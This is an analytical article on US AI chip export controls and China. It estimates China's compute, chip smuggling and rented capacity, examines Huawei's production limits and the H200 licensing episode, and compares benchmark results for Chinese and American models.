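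A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started from what Chinese users and developers need. It estimated that chatbots, business software, surveillance and similar uses keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Allowing for idle time and adding chips for training brought this to about 560,000. The article then assumed that only 20% of China's AI chips are working at any moment, which again gives a total of 2.8 million. The match depends on that 20% figure. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

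According to a Chinese government speech that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. An H100 chip performs about one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 16-bit numbers. If the speech's figure was also for 16-bit operations, China had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, which is fairly close.

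The total has grown quickly since. By autumn 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur estimate 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, or about 2.6 million H100-equivalents on the same conversion. But the institute's total includes about a million rented chips, and it estimates that smuggled chips make up another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Without the rented and smuggled chips, the institute's total would be about 2.7 million, so the two estimates may differ because they cover different chips.

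### Does China have 5% of the world's compute, or 10%?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%. A later estimate based on customs records, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

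The methods explain much of the difference. For the ownership estimate, Epoch divided the leading chip designers' total sales among buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. If a Singaporean company buys a chip and smuggles it to China, this method does not count the chip as Chinese-owned. It also leaves out every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. Customs records show where goods went, so they can include smuggled chips that the Chinese buyer declared on arrival. Epoch added China's domestic production to the customs figures.

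The numbers roughly fit this explanation. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's compute, and ChinaTalk's figures for the smaller Chinese chipmakers come to another 1%. Adding both to the ownership share gives 9% to 10%. The two estimates cover different periods, though, so the fit could be partly luck.

Neither share includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, not use, and most frontier developers, including American ones, do not own the chips they train on. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is 14% of the world's compute. An older figure of 15%, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only the supercomputers in one dataset, so the gap between it and the later 5% may not reflect a real fall in China's share.

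National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute a developer can use in one place. Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, entirely on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power and a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch estimated the number of chips from company disclosures and the site's power, which it worked out from the cooling equipment in satellite images.

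That is five times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1, but only 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute, not counting rented chips. At the top of the range, they would make up more than half.

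Epoch estimated chip smuggling from both the supply end, where chips leave the legitimate supply chain, and the demand end, where they find buyers in China. For the supply end, it listed cases from indictments and press investigations, in which about 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly went to smugglers or disappeared. It lowered that total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it because investigators miss many cases. Epoch's central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade.

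A simplified calculation shows how much the total depends on that guess. If half of the 282,000 reached China and investigators found a quarter of the trade, the total is 564,000. It falls to 176,000 if they found 80%, and rises to 1.4 million if they found 10%. Epoch's full calculation for this end gives a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch also made an estimate from the buyers' end, multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found around 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 that year, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added some chips for buyers who don't use brokers. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. When Epoch combined its two estimates, it gave more weight to the one based on named cases.

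Other estimates roughly agree. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. But ChinaTalk built its estimate on that one, and Epoch took its assumptions about sellers from it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three were independent. A single new case can also change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 chips after prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker.

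Trade records provide a check that does not depend on reporters or prosecutors. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has good reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs, but the buyer has less reason to hide the delivery from Chinese customs, since selling such chips is legal in China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch's median.

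The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because trade statistics rarely match and the server figures include ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the industry research firm SemiAnalysis try to address the second problem by looking at prices. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price they say only AI servers reach. They put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 and say over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is more than a million H100-equivalents. This would fall in the upper part of Epoch's range, though it also covers most of a year that Epoch's range does not.

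The biggest known cases involve companies outside China that looked like legitimate customers. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, and that the company passed most of them to China through brokers. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million of servers to China. A plea deal in a far smaller case, against Hao Global, indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China.

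Universities also buy restricted chips, but in tiny numbers. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found at least 56 of them in Chinese contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, often as part of larger orders for other equipment.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. It reportedly became Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports by 2025, according to C4ADS (2026). A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI found that the company had imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

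The other 50,000 chips, most of them apparently Blackwells, have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown publicly where they are. They could be in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia did not check, and Epoch's model allows for none of them having reached China. If all of them reached China, they would make up about a sixth of Epoch's median estimate.

According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the New York Times alleged in October 2025 that Megaspeed either let Chinese companies use its chips or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties. The two allegations are very different legally, because at the time a Chinese company could generally rent a chip in Malaysia, but sending the same chip to Shenzhen without a licence broke US law.

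The US government has confirmed that it is investigating the cloud company Megaspeed. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises a month later. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments promised to prosecute any criminal conduct that "may have occurred", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

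On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to sell them American technology. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can list a company because of that risk without finding that it has smuggled anything. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Alibaba, whose Singapore unit is also on the list, denies ever diverting restricted chips.

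### Renting chips abroad

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) relayed. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips there and bring the finished models home, so no chip had to enter China.

The business has since grown much larger, mostly in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates that sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Washington may have deliberately left this trade unrestricted. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the trade let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, earned money for American cloud providers, and gave Washington the option of cutting off access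 later.

Estimates of how much US compute China rents through the cloud depend on how many deals remain secret. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the lower bound at 670,000 H100-equivalents, based on reported deals, and the upper bound at 9 million, which is all the compute that was commercially available to rent. King thinks the true figure is much closer to the lower bound. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. That would be an increase from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million.

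In ChinaTalk's newer model, rented chips account for a somewhat lower share, about a fifth of all Chinese compute in November 2026. But they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips, so they make up a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The delay in sending data over long distances should matter little when Chinese companies train models on rented chips, because chips in training mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre. In its April count, ChinaTalk doubted that the companies could use rented chips for large training runs because of this delay. There is also evidence that companies do train this way. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese developers had built recent models on Blackwell chips, which they could get only by renting or from smugglers. Tencent's president has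 warned analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow.

The November 2026 rule, which requires a licence to supply data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies, could stop much of this. ChinaTalk thinks it covers nearly all the visible rented compute that Chinese companies use for frontier work. It estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule actually stops will put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would put it five to six months further behind.

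Even a very effective rule against renting compute would probably slow the growth of China's supply without shrinking it. The Institute for Progress projected that China would have 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, 2.8 million of them rented. If the rule stopped half of the rentals and nothing else changed, China would have 7.4 million. If it stopped all of them, China would have 6 million, well above the 2026 figure of 4.6 million.

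One large gap in the rule is that it exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products a person sees. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A generous reading of the exemption could let much of that business continue, and BIS would have to check that the customer was not using the chips to train other models.

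Chinese companies are also looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China, according to the Hindustan Times article *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Industry insiders told the newspaper that this would be risky and that clusters big enough for training would be hard to find.

Suppliers have already become more cautious. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, before the rule came out.

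### What would China have bought without the controls?

Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The two companies were seeking about as much compute as all of China was renting.

The controls also reduced how much compute Chinese companies got for their money. By April 2025 they had spent almost $18 billion on H20s and received about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the approximate price in several of the smuggling cases. Lack of capital can't explain the difference of about half a million, because the companies had already spent the money. The loss was smaller for companies that wanted chips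 for inference, which the H20 does well.

Even without controls, China would probably have bought fewer chips than the United States. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs projected the largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and the main Chinese ones $102 billion. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American figure at $670 billion. On Goldman's numbers, the Chinese companies account for 12% of the combined spending. They might spend more if they could buy better chips, since a company has little reason to build a data centre it can't fill.

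Electricity supply doesn't seem to be limiting China's computing power. A campus that opened in Inner Mongolia in August 2026 has a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, nearly 12 times what Horinger uses.

Beijing's own purchasing policy accounts for some of the missing chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted their import. Chinese companies had been buying about 45,000 H100-equivalents of H20s a quarter, so half a year without them meant perhaps 90,000 fewer H100-equivalents. The loss was probably much larger in 2026, when Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips and Beijing in effect blocked the H200. Beijing might have welcomed these chips if Washington had never restricted any, so part of this loss could be an indirect result of the controls.

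The table shows how much of China's shortfall each source made up at the end of 2025, when the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. If China would have had a fifth of them without the controls (4 million, roughly in line with its share of the world economy), its legal imports of 460,000 leave a shortfall of 3.54 million. The table treats every Chinese-made, smuggled or rented chip as a replacement for one that China could not import. It uses Epoch's median for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's April estimates for the rest.

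| How China made up the shortfall | H100-equivalents | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million | 26% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 19% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 29% |
| Still missing | 0.95 million | 27% |

On these assumptions, China had about 3.05 million H100-equivalents instead of 4 million, or 24% fewer. Beijing's refusal of the H20 would explain about a tenth of the missing compute. Even without the controls, Huawei would have sold some chips and ByteDance would have rented some abroad, so the table exaggerates how much these sources made up for lost imports. Correcting for that would change the percentages but not the shortfall of 0.95 million.

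Other uncertainties do change the estimate. The shortfall is 1.32 million H100-equivalents if smugglers brought in only 290,000, and almost zero if they brought in 1.6 million. The share of world compute China is assumed to have had without the controls matters even more. At 30%, China would have had 6 million, and about half would be missing. At 12%, its share of the two countries' spending, it would have had 2.4 million, less than it actually got. So 12% is probably too low, since the controls are unlikely to have given China extra compute.

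The example also treats every H100-equivalent as equally useful, which hides China's larger shortage of compute for training. A frontier training run needs thousands of good chips in one place, and Nvidia does not repair smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that America has a 16-fold advantage in compute for training, while its advantage in AI compute as a whole is only about sevenfold, going by Epoch's customs figures.

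## Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

By the end of 2025, Chinese-made chips had replaced perhaps a quarter of the compute that China could not import. Critics of the controls expect that share to grow, largely because of the controls. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on making better chips, and the Chinese government has more reason to subsidise the whole industry. Once China can supply itself, they argue, the United States will lose the influence it now has from being able to withhold chips, even if the controls delay China in the meantime.

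Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, makes this case at length in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026). He argues that Chinese chip factories used to avoid Chinese machines because the machines were worse and the factories had to compete with the world's best. He says the October 2022 controls added "rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts to win these factories as customers. He predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to run with half its machines made in China. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, he adds that American firms have lost market share because of the controls, and therefore have less money for research.

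Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, similarly argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). He was lobbying for permission to sell the H200 at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, likewise said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest here. It had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), and Huang has since put its share at zero. But Nvidia losing the market to Huawei doesn't mean that Huawei can meet the demand.

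### What limits Chinese production

The controls keep China from getting extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints each layer in several passes. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometre generation until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits 224 million.

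Older machines also lower the yield, which is the share of chips that work. In mid-2025 SMIC's reported yields were below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yields are lowest for large chips, because a bigger piece of silicon, or die, is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. By the same formula, about 18% of the 665-square-millimetre dies for Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, would work, and about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies for its successor, the Ascend 950. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, even though that reduced performance somewhat.

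Memory is currently the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 rule took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out during 2026. China's biggest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to make a modern version. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM chips are usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and that CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation in tests. Smuggled memory can cost several times the normal price. In September 2026, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%.

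In software, the controls may well help Huawei. Developers have spent almost two decades improving CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger and has more bugs. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. But every company that has to use Huawei's chips finds problems that Huawei can then fix. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had optimised for Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

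### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 of 2025. It based the estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column of the table converts the chip counts to H100-equivalents using the chips' published speeds.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
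|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the range. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's weaker software leaves more of each chip's capacity unused. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips, and plans systems of up to 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This works well for some tasks but doesn't increase the total number of chips Huawei can supply.

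Epoch AI estimated that Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate assumes that CXMT raises its HBM wafer starts from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM, and that a smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much as CXMT makes. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, but its chips would get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, up from about three.

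The 1% figure leaves out chips that use other types of memory, such as the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. If Huawei still made 750,000 of these chips in 2028, its share would be about 1.4%. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits inference, Huawei's share with Chinese HBM would be 3.2% in 2028.

Recent news suggests that the estimate for 2026 is slightly too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. Epoch AI itself assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, so many of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may not be finished until 2027. Excluding all of them would lower Huawei's share by about half a percentage point.

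### Why some forecasts are much higher

RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025) cited a forecast that Huawei would make 5 million 910C-class chips a year by 2026, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate. The forecast would make sense if silicon were the only limit, but each 910C also needs 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight of the stockpiled 16-gigabyte stacks. Five million chips would therefore need 40 million stacks, three times what all of China had stockpiled.

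Other forecasts use revenue. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew 13.9-fold between late 2023 and the end of 2025, and expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers of these chips in 2027 or 2028. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Revenue can grow this fast because Huawei started from very little and can raise prices while its customers have few alternatives. Even if Huawei becomes the main supplier in China, it could still make only a few percent of what Nvidia makes for the rest of the world.

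The disagreement is partly about which sources to trust. Epoch AI takes its memory figures from SemiAnalysis, whose data Triolo refuses to use because he thinks the firm is invested in showing that the controls work. He puts China's capacity for advanced chips at close to 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Tom's Hardware describes that number as the goal of a fivefold expansion. American Affairs gives an upper bound of 3 million a year for China's AI chip production. Even that many chips would provide less than 8% of Nvidia's compute if they were as powerful on average as Huawei's.

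### What happened when Washington allowed the H200

If closing the market helps Huawei, reopening it should keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Washington tried this in 2026 by approving about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

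Beijing then restricted the purchases itself. In July it moved to allow a limited number to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", as Feng (2026) puts it in *Game-changer?*. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to keep using Chinese chips for inference, according to reporting by The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

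In November two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. That number is hard to believe, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which would be 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Earlier sales can hardly explain the difference, since Kessler's description of them in July as "trivial" included Hong Kong.

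On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason on the earnings call, but Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* quotes her telling CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the chip anywhere. So the halt may have more to do with the chip's age than with the Chinese government.

Chinese companies clearly wanted the H200. By the end of October, an eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Companies do prefer Nvidia when they can get it, but the argument also depends on their being free to choose, and they aren't. Beijing let in some American chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest, and reserved much of the other demand for Chinese suppliers. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors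 and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes this as having one's cake and eating it too. If Beijing approved 200,000 H200s, they would add compute equal to almost a quarter of what Huawei makes in 2026 without making China much more dependent on American chips.

The episode is weaker evidence about what would have happened if Washington had never restricted chips. By 2026 Beijing had seen Washington ban one Nvidia chip after another, then ban the H20 and allow it again within three months. Beijing therefore had good reason to refuse the next offer, because Washington might cut off the supply again. Triolo could be right that the controls pushed China towards self-reliance, even though Nvidia's claim that sales would now reverse this looks wrong.

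### Did China want its own chips anyway?

Beijing's drive for self-reliance is older than the controls. China set up a national chip industry fund in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weak point. CSIS says self-sufficiency in chips was already a top industrial policy before Washington restricted the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. It adds that those restrictions were still a landmark for China's security officials. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) dates the acceleration of this drive to 2019 and correctly predicted that H200 sales would not stop it.

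Triolo rejects the idea that China always pursued self-reliance aggressively, yet his own notes describe the 2014 fund. These accounts can both be true, because the government wanted Chinese chips and paid for them while companies kept buying foreign ones. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024, 15 months after the controls began. So the controls probably made Chinese companies much more willing to buy domestic chips, without changing the government's goals much.

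### Chips and the machines that make them

Export controls on chips give Huawei customers. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can sell, but they also give customers to the Chinese companies that make those products. These effects can work against each other, so the overall effect on China's chip industry depends on which is stronger at a given time.

In 2026 Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand. More customers could push up its prices and help it improve its software, but could not get it more memory. Letting Nvidia sell more chips in China would have taken few sales from Huawei that year. Nvidia's sales would matter more once Huawei has chips to spare, because the competition could leave some of them unsold.

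The evidence that the controls speed up the switch to Chinese suppliers is stronger for chipmaking machines. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls' main effect has been to speed up the use of Chinese equipment and products. Two Chinese toolmakers, AMEC and Naura, have replaced American suppliers at several leading factories, where they learn from running their machines in daily production. Officials have also informally told chipmakers to aim for 50% Chinese machines in new factories. CXMT has been unable to buy American machines since January 2025, but it still made $19.6 billion in profit in the first nine months of 2026, much of which it can spend on Chinese machines.

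Progress is slowest in lithography. China's first domestic DUV machine for 28-nanometre chips reached SMIC in the summer of 2025, about three years late, and SMIC was still testing such machines in early 2026. China is replacing foreign machines faster in other steps, such as etching, where they were easier to replace. AMEC and Naura mostly make machines for these steps.

Triolo concludes that Washington can hold back Chinese toolmakers only by letting American toolmakers compete with them again. He may be right about the toolmakers, but SMIC and CXMT would use the better American machines to make more AI chips, probably within a year or two. Selling finished chips is easier to reverse than selling machines, because Washington can stop the next shipment of chips, while a factory can keep producing for years with the machines it already has.

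### How long the delay could last

Even if the controls speed up China's chip industry, they would leave China with more compute only if the extra Chinese chips outnumbered the foreign ones it lost. In 2026 they clearly did not. Even if the controls had caused all of Huawei's output, it would not have matched the H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba alone had sought for Southeast Asia.

Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's and expects the gap to last until at least 2030. Huawei's output could change faster. In a deliberately optimistic scenario, in which China's memory industry grows far beyond most forecasts, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than twice the compute China had from all sources in autumn 2026. In that scenario, Washington could no longer stop China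 from training very large models by withholding chips, even if American companies could train larger ones.

A working Chinese EUV machine would shorten the delay most. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a project involving Huawei had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and suggested that production would not begin before 2030. In Triolo's best case, which he calls speculative, Huawei and its partners make small numbers of more advanced chips in 2027. Huawei also plans to stack one layer of circuits on top of another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Many of the machines for this fall outside the controls, but Huawei's first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

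Smuggling could help sooner. Huawei has already obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could give it in 2028, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's. This would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

Whether the delay is worth strengthening China's chip industry depends partly on when AI becomes dangerous. If that happens in 2028, the controls will still be keeping a lot of compute from China, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s may be acceptable. If it happens in 2035, China may already make most of the chips it needs, some of them with machines its factories would not have bought without the controls.

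## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI models?

Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months for most of 2026. The controls probably account for a few of those months, but it is hard to say how many because American companies would have been ahead even without the controls.

### How evaluators measure the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Harder tests count for more, so the index can compare models that took different tests. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day. It found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook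 GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

The lag grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release, so the average over every day is larger than the lag in release-day news reports. If a new Chinese model starts out five months behind and the next one comes six months later, the average lag is eight months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests individual models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with models that were two months old. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability *p* that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

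*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the best American model it tested, got 1,260 points and V4 got 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds.

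| Benchmark | Can developers see the tasks? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly not | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |

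V4 nearly matches the American models on several well-known public tests. It does much worse on hacking and on tests that developers cannot see, and CAISI's eight-month estimate depends heavily on those results.

### The dispute over CAISI's tests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's results show the American lead widening, while the index from Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company, shows it roughly constant. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, and outsiders cannot rerun tests that use secret tasks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had ousted two of CAISI's leaders and that CAISI had been unable to publish some assessments. If officials choose which assessments to publish, those may not be typical.

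The private tests are still worth taking seriously, partly because developers can train for public ones, sometimes without meaning to. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says AI companies commonly buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly. Epoch AI, which has no part in the controls, also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

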